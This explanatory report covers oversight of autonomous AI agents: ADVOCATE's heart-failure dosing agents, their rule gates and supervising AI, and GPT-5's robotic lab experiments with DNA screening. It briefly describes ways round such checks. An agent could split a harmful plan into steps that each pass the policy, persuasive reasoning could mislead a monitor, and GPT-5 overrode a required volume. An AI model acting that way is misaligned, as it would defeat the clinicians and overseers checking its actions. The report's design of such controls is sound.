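Under the US federal programme ADVOCATE (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation), AI agents would change the doses of heart-failure drugs. This is harder than renewing prescriptions, which Utah let an AI agent do without waiting for the FDA. ADVOCATE aims to have the FDA authorise the agents as medical devices first. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, chose the programme's teams in September 2026.

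In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. The standard treatment combines four classes of drug, which a clinician introduces and increases over several months, checking the patient's blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. According to Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. Nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman Health, says a single bad dose adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, a kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

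The programme has a budget of $62.7 million, of which ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each building an agent that patients talk to, and Stanford University is building an AI to supervise those agents. Duke University will try out the agents and the supervising AI in five health systems, and Kaiser Permanente will do so in 21 medical centres.

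ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the document that invited bids, sets out a 39-month programme, though ARPA-H calls it a four-year one. Teams have 12 months to build prototypes and another 12 to connect them to hospital systems and prepare them for the FDA. In the last 15 months, health systems will randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care. ARPA-H can drop teams at months 12 and 24. Before each decision, an outside evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tests the agents against cardiologists, first on synthetic patients and then with real people. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic's own physicians judged its agent. ADVOCATE has produced no results yet.

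### What the agent may do alone

A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient, who would use it directly between visits. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page says the agent should adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise autonomously. The invitation to bidders says it would manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions for heart failure, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and atrial fibrillation (a common type of irregular heartbeat).

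ARPA-H lets the health systems decide which situations are risky enough to need a clinician's approval beforehand. They will find it hard to decide this by type of action, because the same action can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. Doubling the dose of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that raises potassium, is routine in someone with healthy kidneys but can stop the heart of someone whose kidneys are failing. Correcting the dose at the next blood test may be too late.

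By month 24, more than 95% of an agent's actions must be appropriate and its rate of serious errors must be below 3%. The table of targets doesn't give a denominator for the error rate. If the rate is per dose change, and a patient needs ten changes to reach the target doses, an agent at the 3% limit would have about a 26% chance of making at least one serious error (1 − 0.97¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. These thresholds are for entering a closely watched trial, not for routine care, but an agent that only just met them would still need a good check between its decisions and the pharmacy.

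### Three designs

Atman and Updoc use different methods to keep the language model from making the final decision. Atman's model reads records and talks to patients by telephone and chat, but a separate rules engine makes the clinical decisions. Hodson reports that the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses and over 100 sequences of questions for assessing symptoms. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons not to give it, then records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*, an ARPA-H award record that matches Atman's project, calls this a "hybrid deterministic-agentic architecture", where "deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same output.

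Updoc's rules system, which clinicians build, checks every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before the action takes effect, according to ARPA-H. For example, if the agent proposes raising a patient's spironolactone from 25 mg to 50 mg, the protocol might require a potassium result from the past week below a set limit, adequate kidney function, and at least four weeks since the last increase. If the potassium result is ten days old, the software blocks the change, whatever reasons the agent gives.

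Atman's engine needs enough medical knowledge to choose a treatment, whereas a gate needs only rules for rejecting unacceptable ones, so it is quicker to write and easier for a clinician to read. However, a gate will let through a second-best treatment that breaks no rule, and it has nothing to check when the agent proposes nothing. For example, a heart-failure patient who gains three kilograms in a week is probably retaining fluid and needs attention, but if the agent misses this, the gate receives no proposal. Catching the omission requires a rule triggered by the patient's weight, like the minimum tests for chest pain.

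Updoc already has a simpler product on the market, which helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Shrestha (2026), in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, analysed the FDA's public record of it. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the formula for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and conventional software calculates the next dose within the clinician's limits. The language model doesn't propose the dose, so this is closer to Atman's design than to a gate. Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* reports that Updoc's platform is going into use at the Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health.

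Shrestha points out that this arrangement moves the risk from calculating the dose to recording the facts it is based on. The model is unlikely to invent an insulin dose, but it can record the wrong unit or miss a symptom of low blood sugar, and even a correct formula will then give the wrong dose. The same could happen in heart failure. If a patient says they feel dizzy "only when I stand up" and the model records "no dizziness", the rules may approve a higher dose of a drug that lowers blood pressure. Deo wants doctors to be able to confirm that the system gives the same answer every time, but a deterministic rules engine can do so only if the language model also extracts the same facts every time. Reading the important facts back to the patient would catch some of these errors, and a home blood-pressure cuff that sends its readings straight to the rules engine would avoid others.

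Tempus has described its design in less detail. Its agent will track health records and data from devices such as home heart-rate monitors, and analyse the patient's data in more depth when something changes. Tempus (2026) says the agent will manage symptoms, medications, rehabilitation and scheduling, and that it can deliver care "without direct human intervention". Neither the company's announcement nor ARPA-H's summary mentions a separate rules system. Tempus may well have one, but if it doesn't, Stanford's supervisor will be the main check on its agent's prescriptions.

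### How a gate checks a prescription

A gate's decisions are only as reliable as the facts it receives. If the agent reports that the potassium is normal, the rules are testing the agent's own account. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this, modelled on how institutions control doctors and judges. Before a pharmacy dispenses an opioid, it requires certain facts, such as a valid licence, from sources the doctor doesn't control, but it doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning.

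In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled substance. The agent can't issue the prescription itself and has to apply to software called the hub.

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for this one request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. The agent takes the identifier to three independent sources: the patient's health record, a drug-interaction service, and the register of clinicians whom the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) allows to prescribe controlled drugs. Each source checks its own fact and returns a signed statement that carries the identifier and an expiry time.
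3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that every statement belongs to this request, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts in the statements. If they satisfy it, the hub either issues the prescription or gives the agent a permit for that one action. Otherwise it refuses. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces.

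Each source signs digitally with a secret key, and the hub holds a matching public key that can verify a signature but can't produce one. The agent therefore can't forge or edit the evidence it carries. The identifier prevents the agent from reusing a clearance given earlier to another patient's prescription.

The policy itself is short. Put in words, the hub permits the prescription if

*the interaction check is clear, and the DEA registration is valid, and the patient is at least 18, and (if the drug is controlled) the registration covers its category, and (if the patient has transferred from elsewhere) the hub has a receipt showing that their old records were released.*

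Under the last condition, one checked action depends on another. The hub issues a signed receipt when the records are released, and that receipt serves as evidence for the prescription.

This is a strong form of outside validation because no part of the decision depends on the agent's explanation. But the example policy guarantees less than it seems to, because it has no condition on the dose or the diagnosis. It would permit ten times the right amount of a drug the patient doesn't need. An AI can't hold a DEA registration, so the valid registration presumably belongs to a clinician, who may know nothing about this prescription. A real policy would need many more conditions, and one for heart failure would start to resemble Atman's thousands of criteria.

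Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true. Somebody has to decide which actions go through the hub, and the agent can do anything else freely. An agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy, so he recommends human review of unusual patterns. His software is a proof of concept, and he reports no measurements of how well it works.

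### Evidence that expires, overlaps or does harm

Checks done in the wrong way can fail even when the sources are trustworthy and the policy is correct. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) describes three such failures in agents that run computer infrastructure, and each has a close parallel in medicine.

In the first, evidence expires before the agent can act on it. The agent needs three facts to switch a company from a broken main database to a standby copy, and each stays valid for a limited time.

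| Check | Time it takes | How long the result stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of the database system | 1.2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| The standby copy is nearly up to date | 1.2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| The broken database is properly isolated | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |

If the agent runs the checks in this order, the update check finishes second, at 2.4 seconds, and its result expires at 7.4. The slow isolation check doesn't finish until 8.4 seconds, so the gate blocks the switch even though all three checks succeeded. The scheduler by He and Yu works backwards from the moment of action, starting the isolation check at 1.2 seconds and the update check at 6.0. Both finish at 7.2 seconds, when all three results are still valid.

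Suppose the heart-failure patient needs a kidney specialist's opinion, which takes ten days, and a potassium result, which stays valid for seven. If the agent orders the blood test first, the result will expire before the specialist replies, and the patient will need another blood test. The agent should ask the specialist first and order the blood test around day eight or nine.

The second failure occurs when two checks share a faulty source. He and Yu's policy requires two independent confirmations that the standby copy is up to date. Two services each charge one cent for a confirmation, while a third charges ten cents to query the database directly. An agent that minimises cost picks the two one-cent services, but both take their figures from the same stalled relay and give the same wrong answer. The cheapest acceptable pair combines one of them with the direct query and costs eleven cents.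 In the clinic, an interaction checker and a kidney-dosing checker may look independent but read the same list of medicines. If the list omits the ibuprofen that a patient buys at the supermarket, both will approve a dose that ibuprofen makes dangerous. An independent check would need another source, such as the patient.

The third arises when a check itself changes the system. An agent may have to freeze a database's storage briefly to find out whether it could reverse a change, and the freeze is risky enough to need its own permission. That permission may need further evidence, and the requests can become circular. He and Yu's solution is to require every check to be less risky than the action it supports, so the chain must end at checks safe enough to need no permission. Doctors face the same problem when the only way to learn whether a patient tolerates a higher dose is to give it. Under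 this rule, a small trial dose could count as a check on a larger one, but it would need its own approval.

He and Yu tested their scheduler in simulation on 1,200 computer-generated infrastructure tasks. It produced a valid set of evidence in 1,075 of them, or about 90%. A scheduler that followed the same rules on independence but ran its checks as early as possible did so in 647. The whole difference came from expired evidence, which spoiled 440 tasks with the early scheduler and 12 with the new one. Both schedulers correctly refused the other 113 tasks. Two simpler methods that ignored independence each ended up with evidence from a shared faulty source in 738 tasks.

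The researchers chose the delays, the faults and the lifetimes of the evidence, so the 90% doesn't predict how a real system would perform. The new scheduler's advantage depends heavily on how quickly evidence expires. In one set of 30 database tasks, the new scheduler succeeded in all of them and the early one in none, but when He and Yu made the evidence last 50% longer, the early scheduler succeeded in 23. Most medical evidence stays valid for days, so careful timing will probably matter less in a heart-failure clinic than in a data centre. The independence of sources matters at least as much, and to check for it the method needs a complete map of what each source depends on. If nobody knows that two laboratories share a faulty batch of chemicals, the scheduler will count them as independent.

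He and Yu didn't model the delay that human approval adds, which is where expiry could matter most in medicine. An agent may propose a higher dose on Friday, with all its evidence in date, and a nurse may approve it on Monday. If the patient has spent the weekend vomiting, their kidney function may have dropped and the higher dose could now be dangerous. The gate has to check the evidence again after the approval, because evidence can expire while the proposal waits for the nurse.

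### Approved actions with unapproved results

A gate checks a request before it takes effect, but carrying out the request may have effects that the gate doesn't check. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes the change and reports success, but it also has an automatic rule that sends a notification whenever an invoice is marked as paid. The approver didn't know about the rule, so the notification goes out without approval even though every check passed.

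Their program, EffectMatch, starts with a list of the changes the approver accepts. It runs the agent's command in a way the database can still undo, records what changed, and compares that with the list. If they match, it makes the changes permanent. If they differ, it reverses everything and stops later steps from relying on the result. If it can't tell whether it has seen all the changes, it treats the outcome as unknown rather than successful. On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let every correct action through and blocked every incorrect one. Real databases contain faults the researchers didn't think to test, so the success rate in practice is presumably below 100%.

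Prescriptions have the same kind of side effect. When a clinician raises a dose from 25 mg to 50 mg, the pharmacy's system may add the new prescription without cancelling the old one, which keeps refilling automatically. The patient has both bottles and may take 75 mg. A program like EffectMatch could catch this if it could see the pharmacy's records and briefly hold the order. It couldn't undo a notification that had already reached the patient's phone.

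Software also cannot put a swallowed tablet into a provisional state. The medical equivalent is to measure the result before taking the next step. After an increase in spironolactone, the approved result is a potassium level within a certain range, and a blood test about a week later shows whether the patient's level is in that range. The gate can block any further increase until the test result arrives, which won't prevent a first mistake but will stop the agent from compounding it.

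### An AI that does some of the reviewing

Even with a gate, something has to look for mistakes that no rule covers. ARPA-H wants a supervisory AI to do this, and its invitation to bidders says that AI's overarching aim is to move beyond having clinicians approve a model's outputs before treatment. The supervisor would read what patients write and what the agent proposes, judge the risk and uncertainty, and let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. It could also halt the agent and switch it to a safe mode. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, told Fierce Healthcare, in *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, that the supervisor will be harder to build than the heart-failure agent.

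Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing than the last. The first filters for outliers, which might include a dose far outside the usual range. The second screens actions against written rules. In the third, an auditing agent researches the case in depth and backs each claim with a reason that a person can inspect. This order saves money because most actions don't need an investigation.

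If only suspicious actions reach the third stage for a full audit, errors that look normal will escape it. For example, an outlier filter would have no reason to flag an increase in spironolactone from 25 mg to 50 mg, which is an ordinary change, even if the patient's kidneys have just failed. An in-depth investigation will also probably take longer than a second, the maximum response time ARPA-H wants from the supervisor by month 24. That delay is acceptable for dose changes, which can wait an hour, but advice to call an ambulance should go out immediately, without an audit.

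A rough calculation shows that the potential gain is large. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 proposed dose changes, or 300, are seriously wrong, and that clinicians catch 70% of the errors they review.

| Arrangement | Changes that clinicians review | Serious errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 300 |
| Clinicians review everything | 10,000 | 90 |
| Supervisor flags 95% of errors and 5% of sound changes | 770 | about 100 |
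| Supervisor flags 50% of errors and 3% of sound changes | 441 | 195 |

In the third row, the supervisor saves more than 90% of the clinicians' work and lets through about ten more errors. The clinicians would find an error in more than a third of the cases they saw, instead of one in 33, which might keep them more alert. As with Qiu and colleagues' method, a human would have looked at most of the remaining errors and missed them.

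The supervisor in the last row lets through more than twice as many errors as clinicians who review everything, but it still judges 95.6% of the changes correctly because most of them are sound. ARPA-H requires a supervisor to exceed 95% in its "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent". If that means the share of all judgments that are correct, the last supervisor would pass. A supervisor that approved everything would also pass, because 97% of the changes are sound. The evaluators at Johns Hopkins should therefore report separately how many of the agent's errors the supervisor catches, and test it on enough planted errors to measure this well.

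Whether the supervisor resembles the third row or the fourth depends largely on its independence. ARPA-H requires teams to develop and train it separately from the agents, partly to avoid what it calls "AI sycophancy". But ARPA-H has also ruled out building new foundation models from scratch, so teams will build both the agents and the supervisor on existing models, of which only a few are good. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia as Updoc's partners. If Stanford's auditor ran on a model from the same family as Updoc's agent, the two could share an error about a drug, much as the two cheap services in He and Yu's example shared a relay. ARPA-H also wants clinicians' feedback to train both the agent and the supervisor, which could teach them the same habits.

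The supervisor may also see too much of the agent's reasoning. ARPA-H's planned link between the two systems would let the supervisor follow and analyse the agent's clinical reasoning. This could help it spot a bad inference, but persuasive reasoning could also mislead it, as Anthropic feared with its own checking model. Stanford could limit that risk by having the auditor reach a verdict from the patient's record before reading the agent's reasoning.

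This design can't replace everything a human reviewer does. A nurse who is unsure about a dose can call the patient, hear that they are short of breath, and learn that they stopped taking their tablets when their husband died. The nurse also holds a licence and is accountable for the decision. Fierce Healthcare quotes a statement by John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns. But many of these patients have no cardiologist to review anything, and a nurse with 10,000 proposals to approve won't call many patients. The supervisor would be most useful if health systems used the time it saves to make those calls.

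### What the FDA has to decide

The heart-failure agents deal with patients directly and no professional reviews each recommendation, so they can't use the American exemption for decision-support software and the FDA has to authorise them as devices for a stated purpose. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the agency can't authorise an AI doctor but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. This is one reason the programme focuses on a single disease.

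Updoc used the easier of two routes for its insulin software, a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Here the existing device was an older program that calculated insulin doses. Shrestha reports that the FDA cleared Updoc's software in December 2025 as a drug-dose calculator. The company submitted tests of the software, its cybersecurity and how people used it, but no clinical tests. The clearance also covers certain future updates if they keep the fixed dosing logic and don't alter the core clinical decisions.

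An agent that manages several heart-failure drugs has no obvious equivalent on the market. Atman plans to use the De Novo procedure, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. According to Hodson, the company will consult the FDA during the first year and run a study at one hospital in "shadow mode", in which the system makes recommendations that don't affect care. At month 12 it will apply for an investigational device exemption, the permission a company needs to test a risky unauthorised device on patients. It aims to submit the De Novo request within 24 months, ARPA-H's deadline for all three companies. The conditions the FDA sets for the first agent it authorises this way will also apply to competitors' later devices of the same kind.

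Under this timetable, companies will request FDA authorisation before the best evidence is available. The large randomised studies, which will measure hospital admissions and deaths, don't start until after month 24, so the first requests will rest on comparisons with cardiologists, shadow-mode results and whatever smaller patient studies the companies have finished. The FDA could wait for the randomised results or authorise an agent on condition that the company keeps collecting data. It hasn't said publicly how much clinical evidence it will require.

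One small trial suggests that the approach can work. Navarese (2026), in *Design and Architecture of a Generative AI-Supported Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT*, reports on 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure. Some received standard care from doctors or nurses, while the others were treated by staff without medical training, who followed an AI assistant's medication advice every two weeks with minimal remote supervision by clinicians. After 12 weeks, the AI-assisted group had better drug treatment in every class and fewer hospital admissions. The clinicians and the assistant never disagreed on a matter of safety, but if about 30 patients had the assistant, that result is still compatible with a serious problem in almost one patient in ten. Some of the benefit may also have come from the regular contact itself.

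How to check updates is also an open question. ARPA-H wants agents that keep learning and regularly receive new models. The condition on Updoc's insulin software protects the dosing formula, but a new language model could record symptoms less accurately without changing the formula. Shrestha notes that the FDA's public documents don't identify the language model in the insulin software or explain how the company controls changes to it. For the heart-failure agents, the FDA could require a company to rerun a fixed set of recorded conversations after each model change and show that the rules engine receives the same facts as before.

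The supervisor's legal status is unclear too. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify it as a Medical Device Development Tool, a category for methods that companies can use to produce evidence about their devices. This would suit a supervisor that only measures an agent's performance, but one that decides which prescriptions go through is part of the patient's treatment, and the FDA might reasonably decide that it needs authorisation as a device itself. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, has said that programmes like ADVOCATE will be critical as the agency works out how to monitor autonomous clinical AI continuously.

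Even if the FDA authorises an agent to adjust spironolactone, whether an AI may write the prescription remains a question for the states.

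## AI systems that order laboratory experiments

Most failed laboratory experiments waste only materials and time, so an agent can usually work with less supervision in a laboratory than in a clinic. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried this on a large scale. GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments that robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory carried out.

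The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, a laboratory breaks open bacteria and mixes the extract with DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with building blocks, salts and an energy source. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that after six rounds of experiments in six months, the system could make a standard green fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, about 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

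### One round of experiments

Each round began with GPT-5 filling in plans for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plan assigned 78 mixtures to four wells each, to show how much the results varied by chance. The other wells held control mixtures and known amounts of the protein for calibration. In the first round, GPT-5 had no earlier results, so it relied on what it had learned in training.

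Software then checked every plan against the laboratory's rules on plate layout, controls, number of repeats, available reagents and the volumes the machines could dispense. Some plans failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 write twice as many as they needed. Other software turned the accepted plans into instructions for the robots, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. The researchers chose not to let GPT-5 write those protocols.

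The robots dispensed the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30°C for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. Software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre and returned the results to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next plates. In early entries, GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%. In the second round, GPT-5 designed cheaper mixtures with similar yields.

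The six rounds tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

People prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling reagents required human oversight. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA design and made a better extract. At about the same time, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the best published recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, but because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

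The 40% saving has a similar problem, because part of it apparently didn't come from GPT-5's designs. Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the published recipe's cost, and the new recipe uses less of both, but the standard reaction in Ginkgo's laboratory contained fixed amounts of them. The researchers also took the $698 figure from the earlier paper without making that recipe again in their own laboratory for comparison.

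### An executable experiment can still be pointless

OpenAI says the software check prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by robots. With the check in place, Smith and colleagues found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates after running them.

In one of the two cases, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received more liquid than the experiment allowed. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units. Every well received only glucose and ribose, two sugars that can't make a protein by themselves. The plate passed the check because the robots could dispense both sugars, but it produced no protein.

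The number of flawed plates, two, is also a poor measure of how many experiments were wasted, because a plate of 78 sensible-looking mixtures would not count as flawed even if the researchers learned nothing new from it.

The researchers tried to judge in advance which plans were worth running. In the first three rounds, another language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored GPT-5's plans. The researchers used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the last round they graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Some of the best mixtures came from plans the AI critic had scored highly and others from plans it had given low scores, and costs fell even in the rounds without scoring. Other things changed between rounds, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results give a laboratory no reason to accept an AI critic's score as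 approval.

The check didn't cover safety either. The experiments were low-risk mainly because people had chosen the test protein, the available ingredients and the laboratory procedures. An agent that could order any chemical or DNA would need separate safety checks, even if the robots could carry out all its plans.

Ginkgo has since opened its laboratory to outside customers. According to Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab powered by autonomous lab infrastructure*, an AI agent called EstiMate reads a protocol written in ordinary language, assesses whether the machines can run it, and quotes a price. The customer still decides whether the experiment is worth the money.

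### How experiments differ from medical tests

The value-of-information rule applies to experiments as well as medical tests, but an experiment's value is harder to calculate. A blood test mostly informs decisions about one patient, while an experiment can inform later experiments, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A calculation based only on the next decision will therefore undervalue the experiment.

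Experiments are also better suited to batches than medical tests are. Suppose each new mixture has a 2% chance of beating the current best. A plate of 78 mixtures takes about 20 hours to react and has a 79% chance of containing at least one improvement (1 − 0.98⁷⁸). Testing one mixture at a time would take 50 attempts on average to find an improvement, or about six weeks of continuous running. A doctor who ordered 78 tests at once would exhaust the patient and produce many false alarms, but a laboratory can repeat any promising result.

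When an agent orders experiments in a batch, it can't learn from the first mixture before choosing the second. The batch also uses up reagents and machine time even if the first few results would have made the rest unnecessary. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and other supplies cost more than staff in laboratories like this, which makes large batches of poorly chosen experiments expensive.

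Failed experiments can still be useful. Mixtures with too much phosphate made almost no protein, which showed GPT-5 where the useful range ended. Attempts to replace two of the more expensive building blocks with cheaper relatives also failed, so later rounds could avoid those substitutes. The plate of glucose and ribose gave the researchers no information about making proteins, but it exposed the error in the code. A reviewer should ask what the laboratory would learn if the experiment failed. An agent judged only by its success rate would have a reason to avoid informative failures and repeat safe variations of what already works.

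Nobody can recover a reagent after a robot dispenses it, but wasting a few dollars' worth of salts is too small a loss to need prior approval.

### Approving a mixture, a plate or a round

The last three rounds took two months and covered 15,264 mixtures on 238 plates. The table shows how much work human approval would have added under assumed review times. A full-time reviewer works about 340 hours in two months.

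| What the reviewer approves | Decisions | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mixture | 15,264 | 2 minutes | 509 hours |
| Every plate | 238 | 30 minutes | 119 hours |
| Every round | 3 | 8 hours | 24 hours |

Approving each mixture would take one reviewer longer than the experiments, so the robots would have to wait. The reviewer would also see thousands of similar requests, and Anthropic's testers became less attentive in those conditions. Approving whole rounds instead would take three working days, about 5% of the two months, even if the laboratory stood idle during the review.

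Batch size matters because a delay in approval holds up the laboratory for just as long whether the reviewer is approving one plate or a hundred. If the agent needed the results of one plate before designing the next, and a scientist took a day to approve each design, the laboratory would be idle for more than half the time.

Reviewing a whole batch also costs less per sample than reviewing samples one at a time. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists a price of $39 per sample to test whether a protein can be made in its cell-free mixture. If a scientist's time costs $120 an hour, a 15-minute review of one sample costs $30, almost as much as the test. A batch of 96 samples costs $3,744, so an hour spent reviewing the whole batch adds about 3%.

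The value of a scientist's one-hour, $120 review depends on what the scientist looks for. If flaws were as rare as in GPT-5's plates (two in 480), catching every one would save an average of about $16 per batch, far less than the review costs. Software can find most of those flaws more cheaply. But if one batch in ten addressed a question that wasn't worth answering, and the scientist stopped half of these, the review would save an average of $187 per batch.

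Batch approval works less well for hazards, because a reviewer can easily overlook one dangerous item among 96. A laboratory could have people approve the permitted ingredients, the budget and the purpose of each round, while software checks every item against those limits. The agent would refer any request for a new ingredient or new DNA to a person. This arrangement resembles the standing orders that let nurses carry out routine tests. GPT-5 worked under a partial version of it, since people decided which ingredients to add to its list.

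### Binding tests as outside validation

In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how the models use reasoning and code to design the structures and sequences of new proteins. Laboratory tests contradicted most of the computer's selections. One experiment concerned small proteins meant to bind to particular target proteins, as many drugs do.

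GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test (凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本*, 2026). OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the proteins. All 322 had passed the computer selection, but only 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

The success rate also varied by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. A drug company that relied on the computer's selection without a binding test would mostly have pursued proteins that don't bind.

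A rate of 10.9% is still useful when tests are cheap, because the laboratory needs only a few good candidates. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but some of its targets were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. GPT-6 did better in a second experiment, where it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

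OpenAI also reported that 43.7% of designs by its latest internal model met the requirements of a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The benchmark uses other software to assess the designs. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer evaluations of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not make the proteins more useful in practice.

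A binding test provides outside validation, but it shows only whether a protein binds to its target. oaoage notes that researchers still have to test whether the protein binds only to that target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe.

Measurements can also mislead when a laboratory picks the best of thousands of mixtures, because some will rank highest partly by luck. Smith and colleagues therefore retested their best mixtures in larger plates and in tubes. One finalist yielded 0.78 grams per litre in the small plates, with a standard deviation of 0.58 across eight repeats, so the first result alone would have been weak evidence. They also tried that mixture on 12 proteins other than the fluorescent one. A standard laboratory method detected six of them and a more sensitive one detected nine, so the mixture works for some other proteins but not all.

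### Screening DNA orders

GPT-5 did not design DNA in the Ginkgo experiments, but testing a new protein usually requires new DNA to encode it, which laboratories often order from specialist suppliers. A supplier can screen the order by comparing its sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and can verify the customer's identity. Because the screening examines the sequence itself, an agent can't get an order through by giving a persuasive reason for it.

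In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders has been mostly voluntary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy, issued on 5 November 2026, that makes screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences. Researchers with this funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems.

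The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, these machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. This puts a check between the agent and the machine, similar to those proposed for prescriptions.

The screening rules don't cover privately funded laboratories. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

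How well suppliers will screen is uncertain. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). NIST's testing should eventually show how close suppliers are to these targets, but its duties under the policy depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). AI-designed proteins also make screening harder, because a sequence may be harmful without closely resembling a known threat. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems on AI-designed sequences.

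Customer checks also rely on someone at the customer's institution being responsible for the order. If an agent orders through a university's account, the supplier can verify the university without learning whether any scientist has read the request. The university has good reason to make sure a scientist has read it, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and violators can lose eligibility for federal funding for up to five years.

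## Medicines manufacturing and the European draft rule on AI

GPT-5 spoiled one plastic plate in Ginkgo's laboratory when it divided by a million instead of a thousand. The same error in a tablet factory could put the wrong dose into a million tablets. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of quality rules for preventing such errors. It covers a factory's buildings, machines, ingredients, staff, procedures and records, and companies apply it to every batch (the medicine from one production run).

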